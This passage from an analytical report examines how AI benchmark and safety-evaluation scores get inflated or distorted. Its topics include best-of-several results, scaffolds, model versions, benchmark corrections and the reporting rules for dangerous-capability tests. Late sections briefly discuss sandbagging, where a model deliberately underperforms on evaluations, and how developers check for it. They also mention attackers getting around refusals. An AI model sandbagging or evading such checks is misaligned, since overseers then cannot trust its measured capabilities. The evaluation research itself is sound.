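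In the official run, five models each got one attempt per problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours of working time. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3%), and the other four models solved none. Epoch AI then made more attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and varying the agent's setup. Across all attempts, Astra solved five problems (7%) at least once. According to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), only the 3% is a benchmark score, because the additional attempts did not follow the fixed protocol.

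| Problem | Attempts that solved it | Cheapest solution |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

The official run solved problems 74 and 126. Every recorded solution to the other three cost more than $300, so repeating the official protocol might not have found any of them. Most of the unsolved problems seem to be much too hard for Astra under these conditions. Of the 63 that it never solved, 56 had between two and five completed attempts each, for a total of 172.

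A small difference in the rules can change whether a solution counts. Astra disproved Problem 1 during the official run of *FrontierMath Erdős*, but Adamczewski and Bloom later removed the solution from the score. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so their software tracked spending at the prices of GPT-5.6 Sol, which were about half as high. After correcting the prices, they found that the solution had cost $405. They note that the correction is imperfect, because the software overstated Astra's remaining budget throughout each attempt and the model might have paced its work differently if it had been shown the correct amount.

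All the attempts in the search together used over $220,000 of computing, compared with roughly $20,000 for Astra's official run. It would be unfair to compare Astra's five solutions with the other models' scores of zero, since those scores come from one attempt per problem at $300. A mathematician who wants a proof would still find the five solutions useful, because Lean can distinguish them from the failed attempts.

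Pooling everyone's solutions gives an even higher number. By 29 October 2026, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's results page. The page labels each solution as part of an official run, another attempt by Epoch AI, or work done elsewhere. The number of failed attempts made elsewhere is mostly unknown, which is why Adamczewski and Bloom describe announced AI solutions as "a numerator without a denominator".

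### Should each model get its best settings?

Fixed settings make models easier to compare, but they can disadvantage a model. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argues that this happened to GPT-5.6 Sol. The official scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction instead, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much output.

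OpenAI trains its models to work with these features and uses them in ChatGPT and Codex, so the higher score is closer to what its customers get. OpenAI has an interest in making this argument, and it tested the change on public games. But ARC Prize later found a large gain from the same two features on its separate Semi-Private games. That test used Astra instead of Sol, but the result makes it unlikely that the improvement came only from tuning the scaffold to the public games.

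Scores from a standard scaffold can also understate what a model could do with a better one. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.6 performed more than twice as well with an experimental scaffold as with the standard one on one of its internal AI research tests.

The main argument against custom settings is that a developer can keep adjusting them until the test score rises. Epoch AI calls this hill-climbing, and warns that using a custom scaffold for each model makes direct comparisons difficult. It considers a standard scaffold usually good enough for comparing models, but thinks leading products such as Claude Code are needed to find out what the best systems can do. ARC Prize likewise uses its two scaffolds to answer different questions and now publishes both results, as hardware benchmarks do with base and peak results.

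The model's contribution can also be hard to separate from the scaffold's. ARC Prize tested Astra with a third scaffold, PRO-LONG, which let it write and run code. Astra built programs to read the game board, search for moves and plan. ARC Prize regards the results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, and points out that the people who set the human baseline had no such tools.

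A fair compromise is to let each developer choose its settings within a fixed tuning budget, using problems that don't count towards the score:

1. Agree on which settings developers may change, how many combinations they may try and how much computing they may use.
2. Choose the settings on a separate set of similar problems.
3. Fix those settings, run the test and report the result whatever it is.

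As with checkpoints, choosing settings on problems separate from the scored ones prevents lucky results from inflating the score. ARC-AGI-3 already allows this, because developers can choose settings on the public games and ARC Prize can report scores on the Semi-Private ones.

A tuning budget limits how many settings each developer can try. Trying more settings can find one that is truly better, so without a limit the comparison would partly measure how much tuning each developer did. The limit doesn't make the comparison perfectly equal, because developers know their own models best and may need fewer tries to tune them. Setting aside problems for tuning is also difficult when a benchmark has few.

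Developers could still choose different settings for different tasks, such as maximum effort for coding and high effort for tool use. The average would then include real specialisation, but customers can often reproduce it more easily than a mixture of checkpoints, because anyone who can set the effort level for each request can follow the same rule if they know what kind of task they have. If Anthropic had used separate problems to choose high effort for tool use, the 62.7% on MCP-Atlas would have been a fair score for a customer who also used high effort for those tasks.

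## Scores measured on different dates

The results behind a single average are often measured weeks or months apart. The gap matters only because several things tend to change in the meantime. The developer may put a new model behind the same product name, or the benchmark's owner may correct its questions or marking. The servers and software that run the test may break or improve. The answers may also leak into a model's training data or onto websites the model can search.

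### Why scores drift in both directions

Software faults mostly push early scores down. Epoch AI found that companies serving open models were noticeably worse at running new models than established ones, and notes that new releases tend to have bugs that disappear over time. When Epoch AI tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro soon after its release, ten of the 290 FrontierMath problems still failed with connection errors after at least ten retries each, and it marked them as wrong. The model scored 38%, but would have scored about 39.4% if it had solved those ten problems at the same rate as the others.

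Leaked test answers raise later scores only if the model can access them. A finished checkpoint's training data can't change, so an answer that appears online afterwards helps that checkpoint only if it can search the web. A newer checkpoint may have been trained on the answer. Anthropic suspects that such contamination inflated Claude Opus 4.6's score of 99.8% on the 2025 AIME, a school mathematics competition.

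Better checks for cheating can lower scores. A month after releasing Opus 4.6, Anthropic ran an improved detector on its results for BrowseComp, the test of web research. For the single-agent result, it marked three more solutions as wrong without retesting them, which lowered the score from 83.97% to 83.73%. For the multi-agent result, it blocked the leaking websites and reran the 11 suspect problems. The agents solved eight of them again, and the score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. Such a check can't raise a score, because it examines only the problems the model appeared to solve.

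Since these changes go both ways, always replacing the old score with the new one need not bias the average, but keeping the higher score biases it upward. If each test date adds a random error with a standard deviation of 2 points, the higher of two scores will be 1.1 points too high on average, by the formula for the sampling term, even though the model hasn't changed.

### OpenAI's o3 before and after release

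OpenAI reported a score of just over 25% on FrontierMath when it demonstrated its o3 model in December 2024. Earlier models such as GPT-4 had scored less than 2%, according to Fortune (2025). TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3* reports that Epoch AI measured about 10% after OpenAI released o3 in April 2025.

The two tests used different versions of the model and different amounts of computation. The December model was a prerelease version. Candid.Technology's *OpenAI’s o3 model scores lower than initially promised* quotes Wenda Zhou, a member of OpenAI's staff, as saying that the company had since made the model cheaper to run and more useful in general. On computation, Gülen (2025), in *OpenAI’s o3 claimed 25%, independent test says “try 10”*, notes that OpenAI's research chief had attributed the 25% to "aggressive" settings, and that OpenAI had also published a lower bound.

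OpenAI may also have used the earlier set of 180 FrontierMath problems, but that probably can't explain the whole gap. A model that solves 25% of 180 problems has solved 45. If the 290 problems that Epoch AI used include all 180, those 45 solutions alone would give the model a score of 15.5%.

The scores on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles, are easier to interpret because ARC Prize tested both versions on its own set of 100 semi-private tasks. The figures below come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) and *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025).

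| Version of o3 | Setting | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Preview, December 2024 | 6 samples per task | 75.7 |
| Preview, December 2024 | 1,024 samples per task | 87.5 |
| Released, April 2025 | Low effort | 41 |
| Released, April 2025 | Medium effort | 53 |

OpenAI confirmed to ARC Prize that the released o3 was a different model from the preview, had less computation available, and was tuned for chat and other products. OpenAI had also trained the preview on 75% of ARC-AGI's public training set. It did not train the released model directly on ARC-AGI, although ARC Prize thinks some indirect exposure is likely. These four scores don't show how much each difference mattered.

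Using the higher figure on both benchmarks would give o3 scores of 25% and 87.5%. The released model scored about 10% on the first and, at medium effort, 53% on the second. In an average of ten benchmarks, using the two higher figures would add about 5 points.

The released model also failed to return many answers. At medium effort, it returned 93 of the 100, and ARC Prize counted the missing seven as wrong. At high effort, it returned only 37, of which 82% were correct. ARC Prize kept that result off its leaderboard because the tasks that finished first were easier. A composite built from the highest available scores could easily have included the 82%.

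When Epoch AI had trouble connecting to the model DeepSeek-V3.2, it avoided a bias toward easy problems by drawing 100 FrontierMath problems at random and retrying them until every one finished. The smaller sample makes the standard error about 1.7 times as large as it would be with all 290 problems.

### Near-final and experimental versions

Developers often test a model shortly before they finish it. xAI ran every evaluation in its *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) on what it calls a "near-final release checkpoint". An average of those scores could be a valid single-configuration score, but it would describe a model that customers never received. The difference may be small, since accuracy on one benchmark varied by only 1.7 points over the last 30 checkpoints of the 1-billion-parameter models described earlier. That result is weaker evidence about traits such as refusing harmful requests,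 which a short final round of safety training could change a lot.

xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reports results from the final deployed checkpoint unless it notes otherwise. But the outside testers had only an early snapshot, so their findings and xAI's scores may describe slightly different models. Anthropic also uses the final snapshot of Opus 4.6 by default, but makes exceptions for many of its dangerous-capability tests.

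In April 2025, the version of Meta's Llama 4 on LMArena, the voting site formerly called Chatbot Arena, was an experimental variant. *Nobody's Perfect*, an article on Techstrong.ai, reports that Meta admitted to promoting benchmark scores from a different version than the one it offered.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh and colleagues revealed that Meta had tested 27 private variants before the launch. They found that a few developers could privately test several variants on the site and withdraw the scores they didn't want, and they argue that this biased the leaderboard upward. If all 27 variants had been equally good, with independent, normally distributed errors, the top score would have been about two standard errors too high on average through luck alone.

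Releasing the winning variant would have removed the difference between the tested and released versions, but the variant's score would still have partly reflected luck. A reader who averages the variant's LMArena score with the released model's scores on other tests also gets a composite of two models, even if each developer publishes only one score per test.

### Corrections to a benchmark

Correcting a benchmark's questions can change scores more than a new model does. In June 2026 Epoch AI replaced FrontierMath with a second version after an audit found errors in 42% of the problems. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, it corrected 123 problems and removed 5 in the three easier tiers, and corrected 12 and removed 7 in Tier 4, the hardest. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the rankings on the new version as similar to the old ones and the scores as higher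 across the board.

The size of the jump is less certain. Digital Applied (2026), a company blog, reports that GPT-5.5 scored about 35% on the old Tier 4 and 72.5% on the new one. The private part of the old tier had 48 problems, so 35% is about 17 of them. If GPT-5.5 had kept all 17 and solved all 12 corrected problems, it would have 29 of the 41 private problems in the new version, or 71%. The reported 72.5% is slightly more than the corrections alone could produce. If both numbers are right, a different setting or some luck probably helped, but most of the increase could have come from the corrections.

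When an average mixes scores from the two versions, the direction of the error depends on which models were tested on which version. If an older model was tested only on the old version and a newer one only on the corrected version, the older model looks too weak by comparison, and the difference between their scores overstates progress.

Smaller repairs can also be applied unevenly. In January 2026 Epoch AI corrected the wording of one Tier 4 problem and reran it, but only for models that had scored over 10% on the tier. Just two of them, GPT-5.2 Pro and GPT-5.2 at high effort, solved it. The rule saved money, and the weaker models would probably have failed anyway, but only the stronger models had a chance to gain the extra 2.1 points.

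### Corrections to the analysis

A score can also change without anyone running a new test. METR calculates its time horizons by fitting a curve to results from roughly 230 tasks, typically with eight attempts at each. In early 2026 it found a mistake in regularisation, the part of the fitting method that discourages extreme values. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that fixing the mistake lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%, and those of earlier models by less.

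A 20% cut means the uncorrected figure was 25% higher than the corrected one. If horizons double every 131 days, as METR estimated for the period since 2023, that difference equals about six weeks of progress. A reader who kept the higher published figure for each model would preserve the mistake and overstate the horizons of recent models the most.

METR can easily fix this by recalculating every model's horizon with the corrected method, because the original results still exist. Epoch AI did something similar when it found a fault in its grading program and regraded old answers. New questions are harder to deal with because old models haven't answered them.

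### Linking two versions of a test

The most direct solution is to run the old model on the new version of the benchmark. If the developer has withdrawn that model, a tester can run another unchanged model, called an anchor, on both versions at the same settings and use the difference between its scores to adjust the old model's score. Exam boards call this linking and use it to compare students who sat different papers.

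In this invented example, each version has 200 questions, and the two versions have no questions in common.

| Model | Version 1 (%) | Version 2 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Old model (withdrawn) | 45 | not tested |
| Anchor | 50 | 58 |
| New model | not tested | 63 |

The new model's estimated lead over the old one is 10 points. Their measured scores differ by 18 points, but the anchor scored 8 points higher on version 2, so the old model would probably have scored about 53% on that version.

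The error is larger than it looks, because the adjusted lead depends on four scores:

(63 − 58) + (50 − 45) = 10

Each score has a standard error of about 3.5 points. If the four errors were independent, the standard error of the lead would be 3.5 × √4, or 7 points. It is smaller in practice because each bracket compares two models on the same questions, so some of their error cancels. If the two models' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of the lead is 5 points and its 95% interval runs from about 0 to 20 points.

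The 8-point shift has a standard error of 5 points because the anchor's two scores come from different questions. The shift would be much more precise if the versions shared most of their questions. Using four equally suitable anchors instead of one would lower the standard error of the lead from 5 points to 3.9. Running the old model on version 2 would lower it to 3.5, so retesting is better when possible.

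These calculations assume that the new version changes every model's score by the same amount, which often isn't true. A model too weak to solve any of FrontierMath's corrected problems would gain almost nothing from the corrections, while a strong model could gain a lot. The anchor should therefore be about as capable as the model whose score the tester wants to adjust. With several anchors of different ability, the tester can check whether the shift grows with the score and, if it does, fit a line instead of adding a constant.

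METR's change of task suite in January 2026 shifted models' time horizons unevenly. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) expanded the suite from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31. METR estimated horizons for mostly the same models on both suites, though it carried over three old estimates. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days with the old suite to 131 days with the new one. It would have stayed the same if the new tasks had multiplied every model's horizon by the same factor.

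METR keeps the two editions of its results separate on its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which lets readers compare models within one edition. This is safer than using whichever edition gives each model the higher score.

### Averaging over several dates

If scores fluctuate from day to day, a tester can spread the runs over several dates and average the results. Anthropic did this for Opus 4.6 on Terminal-Bench 2.0. It ran each of the 89 tasks 15 times, in three batches at different times, to reduce what it calls "temporal variance". The published score of 65.4% is the average of all 1,335 attempts.

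Spreading the runs matters because more runs on a single day can't remove an error that affects the whole day. Suppose the day adds an error with standard deviation τ, and each run adds its own with standard deviation ω. With n runs divided equally over b dates, the standard deviation of the average is

√(τ²/b + ω²/n)

Suppose the standard deviation between dates (τ) is 1 point and the standard deviation between runs on the same date (ω) is 2 points. The average of 15 runs on one date then has a standard deviation of 1.1 points. Splitting the 15 runs evenly over three dates reduces this to 0.8 points. Reporting only the best of the three batch averages, instead of the average of all 15 runs, would make the score about 1.1 points too high on average.

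Averaging scores from two dates is the wrong choice when something has changed permanently between them. If a fault cut off the model's answers on the first date and the tester has since fixed it, the average keeps half of the fault's effect on the score, so the tester should discard the affected results. If the developer changed the model between the dates, the average describes neither version, and the two sets of results need separate rows.

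### Several scores in one index

The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, is subject to all these problems. When a model has several scores on the same benchmark, such an index needs a rule for handling them. It could average them, keep the highest, or enter each separately, which gives that benchmark extra weight for that model.

Keeping each model's highest score favors popular models, because they tend to have more results. With a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of five scores is 2.3 points too high on average, while a single score has no such bias. If every model had the same number of results and similar noise, the bias would do little harm. It would make the benchmark look easier, and the fit would absorb most of it.

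Averaging removes this advantage, but it doesn't help when scores from two different models are recorded under one name. The preview and released versions of o3 scored 87.5% and 53% on ARC-AGI-1, and their average of about 70% would be wrong for both. An index has to treat them as two models before it applies any rule for repeated scores.

One advantage of a joint fit is that it can automatically link the old and new versions of a revised benchmark, such as FrontierMath. It does this by treating them as two benchmarks, each with its own difficulty, and using the models that were run on both to connect them, provided there are enough such models. Treating the versions as one benchmark would make newer models look more capable than they are.

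New data can also change the estimate for an old model, because the fit estimates all models and benchmarks together. Tech Jacks Solutions reported an index score of 159 for GPT-5.5 Pro when that model set a record, and Epoch AI's *AI in math* later gave GPT-6 Astra 166. The 7-point difference includes both the gap between the models and any change in the scale between editions. To measure progress, a reader should take both scores from the same edition, even if an earlier edition gave one of the models a higher score.

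## Safety assessments that take the highest score on purpose

Developers also test whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon, break into computers or automate AI research. They may deliberately overstate a model's ability on these tests as a precaution. Most leading developers publish the results in model reports, according to *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), which compares reports from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind with a reporting standard called STREAM.

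### How developers handle several versions

Anthropic openly took the highest score in its safety assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. During training, it tested several snapshots with full safety training, several helpful-only snapshots, and the final release candidate. Some did better on tests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, and others on cybersecurity or autonomy. Anthropic counted every score that any snapshot had achieved, and called this a "conservative approach". For each automated CBRN test, it reported the highest score from any snapshot as an estimate of the model's "capabilities ceiling".

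Anthropic followed the same rule in July 2026 for the chemical and biological tests of Claude Opus 5. For Claude Mythos 5.1 in September, however, Anthropic reports that it ran the automated tests about novel weapons on the final version but took several scores on tests about known weapons from an earlier helpful-only snapshot, because refusals would have lowered them. Two pages earlier in the same document, Anthropic writes that all the tests used the final snapshot, so a reader who relied on that statement would credit some scores to the wrong version.

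OpenAI instead gave a specialised model its own system card. It trained GPT-Rosalind-5.5 from GPT-5.5 to be better at biology, and reports that the new model reached its "High" threshold for biological and chemical danger but not the "Critical" one. This rating applies to one model, whereas a composite would have attached the biology result to the whole GPT-5.5 family. OpenAI left out general results from outside biology because it considers the two models comparable there, so a reader who wants a full profile still has to combine two sets of results. xAI uses the final checkpoint for Grok 4.20 by default.

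### The argument from unequal costs

A danger test can fail in two ways. It can miss an ability that the model has, or raise a false alarm about one that it lacks. Suppose that a miss costs M, a false alarm costs F, and the model has the dangerous ability with probability p. Stronger safeguards are then worthwhile if

p × M > (1 − p) × F, or equivalently p > F / (F + M)

If a miss costs 20 times as much as a false alarm, the developer should add safeguards whenever p is above about 5%.

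This reasoning suits what Anthropic calls rule-out tests, which make up most of its danger tests. A low score on such a test shows that the model lacks a certain ability, while a high score shows only that the test can no longer rule out danger. A false alarm may also change very little. Opus 5 scored 0.802 on one virology task, where Anthropic considers anything above 0.80 notable. Luck could easily explain a margin of 0.002, but Anthropic already applied the relevant safeguards to models of this strength.

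The protection gained by taking the highest score depends on how many results it is chosen from. In this invented example, the danger threshold is a score of 50, and each result has a standard error of 3 points. All snapshots of a model are equally capable, and their errors are independent. The table shows how often the highest result falls on the wrong side of the threshold.

| Number of results | False alarm for a model with a true score of 45 | Miss for a model with a true score of 52 |
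|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 25% |
| 3 | 14% | 2% |
| 10 | 39% | less than 0.01% |

Taking the highest of ten results almost eliminates misses, but it raises false alarms for more than a third of the safe models. The developer could do better by averaging the ten results and lowering the threshold to 48.5, halfway between the two models. Both error rates would then be about 0.01%. Averaging would help less with real snapshots, because they answer the same questions and share some of their errors. But when snapshots differ only by luck, lowering the threshold is a better precaution than taking the highest score, because the developer chooses the safety margin instead of letting it depend on the number of snapshots. Taking the highest score makes more sense when the snapshots differ in capability, since an average would hide the strongest one.

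Using the highest score is harder to defend in a rule-in test, which is meant to show that a model has a dangerous ability. Anthropic expects "consistent, reliable performance" in such tests, and the highest of several attempts can't show that. Yet on a virology task about influenza, Anthropic used Opus 4.6's best of five attempts, which scored 0.79, to judge the model level with the rule-in threshold of 0.80.

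Anthropic used an average for another threshold that depends on reliability. Opus 4.6 solved an average of 21.24 of 45 hard software problems over ten trials, just below the threshold of 22.5. If the number solved had a standard deviation of only one problem between trials, the best of ten would have been about 22.8, above the threshold.

False alarms also make tests lose their usefulness sooner. Once models regularly exceed a rule-out threshold, the developer has to rely on other evidence. By February 2026, Anthropic considered most of its automated AI-research tests uninformative for this reason. Opus 4.6 had scored 0.6124 on one set of tasks with a rule-out threshold of 0.6, a margin small enough for a slight upward bias to matter.

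Anthropic instead relied mainly on a survey in which 16 technical staff judged whether Opus 4.6, given better tools, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Five initially said this was likely or already possible. Anthropic contacted all five, partly because several had given other answers that seemed inconsistent with this one. It found that each had either judged a different or easier threshold or become more pessimistic on reflection, and it reported the result as 0 out of 16. The corrections may all have been right, but checking only the alarming answers could lower the count and never raise it. This possible bias runs in the opposite direction from the automated scores, which erred on the side of caution.

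### Who could use the strongest snapshot

If an early snapshot scores highest on a virology test but the developer never releases it, someone who misuses the public product gets the weaker final version. The early score is still relevant if the final model has the same knowledge but refuses to share it, because an attacker may get around the refusals. Scores from helpful-only models are useful because they approximate what a successful attacker could get.

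Some people also have legitimate access to a less restricted version of a model. For example, Anthropic released the same model parameters as Claude Fable 5.1 for the public and as Claude Mythos 5.1, which has fewer safeguards, for vetted users. A score measured without the public safeguards describes a system these users can run.

An ability that the final model has actually lost is harder for an outsider to recover. Someone who stole the parameters might restore it with further training, or might steal an earlier snapshot that still had it, but someone who can only send requests to the model can do neither. The highest score across snapshots is therefore a more realistic measure of the risk from theft than of the risk from ordinary misuse.

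Autonomy risks are different because a model could do harm inside the company before its release. If staff give an unreleased snapshot access to important systems, its abilities matter even if the public never gets it. Each snapshot used this way needs its own assessment, and the final model's scores can't replace it.

### Threats that need several abilities

Even if someone intent on misuse could get any one of the snapshots, a composite can still exaggerate the danger. Suppose a harmful project has two steps, and the developer considers a 60% success rate on either step dangerous. The last column shows the chance that both steps succeed, assuming they are independent.

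| | Step A | Step B | Both steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snapshot 1 | 70% | 44% | 31% |
| Snapshot 2 | 50% | 68% | 34% |
| Final snapshot | 57% | 56% | 32% |
| Highest on each step | 70% | 68% | 48% |

The composite crosses both thresholds, but no single snapshot crosses both. The exaggeration also grows with the number of steps. A model that succeeds at each step of a five-step project 60% of the time completes the project 8% of the time. A composite that shows 70% on each step implies a success rate of 17%, more than twice as high.

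Someone with access to both early snapshots could reach the 48% by using one for each step, provided the second could continue the first one's work. But someone misusing models is more likely to combine several public ones, perhaps from different developers. The relevant composite would then include other developers' models and exclude the unreleased snapshots, so the highest score across one developer's snapshots could be too low or too high.

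Anthropic says a model crosses its novel-weapons threshold if it lets a well-resourced team design and deploy a weapon from start to finish without recruiting one of a small number of world-leading specialists. The work includes checking the design, formulating the agent and spreading it. High scores on separate tests of these abilities wouldn't show that any one model can do all of them.

A test can avoid the problem by requiring all the steps together. Anthropic's virology tasks have one score for designing genetic sequences, one for laboratory protocols, and an end-to-end score. On the first task, Opus 4.8 scored 0.88 and 0.87 on the two parts but only 0.77 end to end, below the 0.80 that Anthropic treats as notable. The end-to-end score matches the product of the other two, as do the other three end-to-end scores that Anthropic lists for Opus 4.8 and an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview.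 Multiplying the highest part scores from different snapshots would therefore overstate what any single snapshot could do, whereas the highest end-to-end score would overstate it only through luck.

In another of Anthropic's tests, a model has to design DNA fragments that assemble correctly and also get past DNA suppliers' screening. In February 2026, Anthropic found that its models could do one or the other, but none could reliably do both. Reporting only the best score for assembly and the best score for evasion would have hidden this weakness.

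Long projects can expose weaknesses that short tests don't measure. Opus 5 did about as well as Anthropic's stronger model, Claude Mythos 5, on the company's automated biology tests. Anthropic then gave both models 24 hours and a $10,000 budget to design 30 proteins that would attach to one muscle-regulating protein but not to a nearly identical related protein. Mythos 5 delivered all 30 designs, ranked and checked. In one attempt, Opus 5 stopped trying to distinguish between the two proteins and delivered 17 unranked designs. In the other, it delivered nothing and produced no output for the last eight hours.

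Anthropic used this result as evidence that Opus 5 was the less dangerous of the two. The evidence is thin because Mythos 5 made only one attempt and Opus 5 made two, both with an early snapshot. If the strongest snapshot sets the ceiling for the automated tests, an early snapshot's failure on the longer project shouldn't count for much, because the final version might have succeeded.

### Why the highest score can still be too low

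Taking the highest score removes bad luck, but it can't correct a problem that affects every result. If poor tools lower all the scores by 10 points, and picking the best of ten equally good snapshots adds 4.6 points (as it would with a standard error of 3), the reported score is still more than 5 points below what the model could do with good tools. Evaluators call this shortfall under-elicitation.

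On a test of making computer code run faster, Opus 4.6's best result was a 190-fold speedup with Anthropic's standard scaffold and a 427-fold speedup with an experimental one. Anthropic estimates that a 200-fold speedup would take a human expert about 8 hours and a 300-fold speedup about 40 hours. The change of scaffold therefore moved the model from just below the 8-hour mark to well above the 40-hour one. More trials with the standard scaffold might never have produced a speedup that large.

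Faulty marking can have a similar effect. On the DNA screening test, Opus 4.8 succeeded for seven of the ten viruses and related agents, while the generally stronger Mythos Preview succeeded for none. Anthropic believes Mythos Preview used a reasonable approach that the marking program wrongly penalised. If every snapshot had used the same approach, the highest score would still have been zero.

Removing safety training doesn't guarantee a model's best effort either. Anthropic found that the helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 refused or underperformed on a small fraction of harmful or dual-use biology tasks. A model might also hold back on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. thezvi describes a check in which another Claude model searched 1,000 transcripts from four Opus 4.6 snapshots for refusals and deliberate mistakes.

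Anthropic also tested Opus 4.6 for sandbagging on two sets of biology questions by suppressing patterns of activity inside the model associated with recognising a test or refusing a request. Neither change significantly affected the scores. This is some evidence against sandbagging on those questions, but it doesn't show how the model behaves on longer or more dangerous tasks.

The most realistic tests are the hardest to repeat for every snapshot. In one of Anthropic's trials, experts with doctorates used a model to help them write a protocol for making a difficult virus. Those using Opus 4.6 worked with a single early snapshot for three days, and their protocols averaged 6.6 critical failures. An earlier group using Opus 4.5 had four days and averaged 5.6. The extra day may explain why the group with the older model did better. Both results were far from the danger threshold of 1.8 failures,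 but the three-day result is a poor estimate of the best experts could do with Opus 4.6.

For some measures, the lowest number is the cautious one. A careful developer would look for the fewest critical failures in this trial and the lowest rate of refusing harmful requests in a test of safeguards. Reporting the highest refusal rate from any snapshot would make the model look safer than it is.

### Comparing one model's highest score with another's

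Highest scores are also a poor basis for comparing models, because the expected maximum grows with the number of results. Suppose a developer tested ten equally good snapshots of its new model and three of its old one, and the scores had independent errors with a standard error of 3 points. The new model's highest score would be about 2 points higher on average, even if the two models were equally capable.

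Anthropic gives the number of trials for many tests but is less precise about the number of snapshots. In its cards for Opus 4.6 and Opus 5, it describes running the danger tests on "multiple" snapshots. The description of Opus 4.6 implies at least five: two or more with safety training, two or more helpful-only, and the final candidate.

The number of attempts per snapshot also affects the score. If Anthropic took the best of five attempts at the virology tasks for each of five snapshots and reported the highest, the published score would be the best of 25. If the snapshots were equally good and their errors independent, that score would be about 2.0 standard deviations too high, compared with 1.2 for the best of five. Opus 4.6 scored 0.79 on the influenza task, lower than Opus 4.5 (0.845) and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (0.89). Readers can't tell whether Opus 4.6 was worse at the task without knowing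 how many results each score came from.

The same uncertainty affects Anthropic's comparison of Opus 5 (0.59), Opus 4.8 (0.47) and Mythos 5 (0.56) on a multiple-choice virology test. The Opus 5 score is the highest across snapshots, while the Opus 4.8 score may come from the final snapshot alone, Anthropic's default for that model. Chance variation among a handful of snapshots probably can't explain Opus 5's 12-point lead over Opus 4.8.

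The 3-point lead over Mythos 5 is much less secure. When Anthropic updated the test to support newer models' effort settings, the order reversed, with Opus 5 scoring 0.55 and Mythos 5 scoring 0.59. This shows that a gap of 3 or 4 points means little on this test, and Anthropic doesn't consider the differences meaningful. The reversal doesn't show that the number of snapshots affected the earlier scores.

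An upward bias in an older model's score can stop being cautious when a developer uses that model as a reference point. Suppose the older model has a true score of 55, but the developer reports the best of ten snapshots, which is 59.6 on average. The new model has a true score of 57, and the developer tests it once. The new model will usually appear less dangerous than the older one, although it is more dangerous. The cautious choice would be to use a high estimate for the new model and an average one for the older model.

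Such comparisons can determine how much testing a model gets. Anthropic ran only automated chemical and biological tests on Opus 4.8, without expert trials, because it judged the model no more capable than Mythos Preview. It gave a similar reason for Opus 5, with Mythos 5 as the reference. An inflated score for the reference model could lead a developer to skip expert trials that might have shown the new model to be more capable.

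## Reporting rules for aggregate scores

A reader judging an aggregate score needs to know which configuration it describes and how many results the developer chose from. Several organisations have written rules for reporting AI evaluations, but these mostly cover individual tests and address averages only indirectly. People who benchmark computer hardware have faced the same problem for longer and have a more direct solution.

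### Which version a score describes

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological danger, has the most detailed rules on model versions. A developer's report can earn a full point, half a point or nothing on each of the standard's 28 criteria.

To earn half a point on model versions, a developer must state which versions it tested, whether any was identical to the released one, and whether the safeguards were in place. It must also label the versions used in each test. If it tested only earlier or alternative versions, it must also estimate how their capability differs from the released model's to earn a full point. It could do this by running both versions on a benchmark that is still hard for them, or by describing the differences in training and their likely effect.

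Models with safeguards don't always score lower on tests of dangerous capabilities. McCaslin and colleagues point out that OpenAI's o1 scored higher with safeguards than without them on two chemical and biological tests.

The rule has a gap when a developer reports the highest of several scores. Suppose a developer tests four early snapshots and the released model. STREAM requires an estimate only when every tested version is an earlier one, so the developer doesn't have to give one, even if the highest score came from an early snapshot. Listing all five versions next to the score also seems to satisfy the labelling rule, although readers couldn't tell which version produced it. The criteria on elicitation and performance don't mention figures that combine versions. A report that follows STREAM therefore shows the version term when a developer tests a single unreleased snapshot, but may omit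 it for a composite score.

A developer can show which configuration produced each score by naming a default and marking the exceptions. xAI does this for Grok 4.20, which can run as one agent or several. Results are for the single-agent mode unless xAI notes otherwise, and multi-agent results have their own column, with a dash where there is no result. The separate columns matter because neither mode was always better. On two tests of how readily the model tells users what they want to hear, the multi-agent mode had a lower rate on one (0.03 against 0.04) and a higher rate on the other (0.38 against 0.35), so combining the lower rate from each test would describe neither mode.

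*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) focuses on the test instead of the model. Its public database places every score in a hierarchy of up to five levels: a family of related benchmarks, a composite index, the benchmark, a part of it such as a school subject, and the scoring rule. In the paper's example, "GPT-5 achieves 0.994 on MATH" means accuracy on the advanced part of a benchmark called MATH-500, as listed by the company Artificial Analysis. The hierarchy helps readers break down an average, but it doesn't identify the checkpoint or the effort level.

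The database maps different spellings of a model's name to one identifier, so that one model doesn't appear as several. Reuel and colleagues give "gpt-4", "gpt-4-0613" and "OpenAI GPT-4" as an example. But "gpt-4-0613" is a dated version, and OpenAI used the name GPT-4 for several versions, so merging the names could put scores from different versions in the same row. The database also flags differences in test setup, which may reveal some of these mixed rows.

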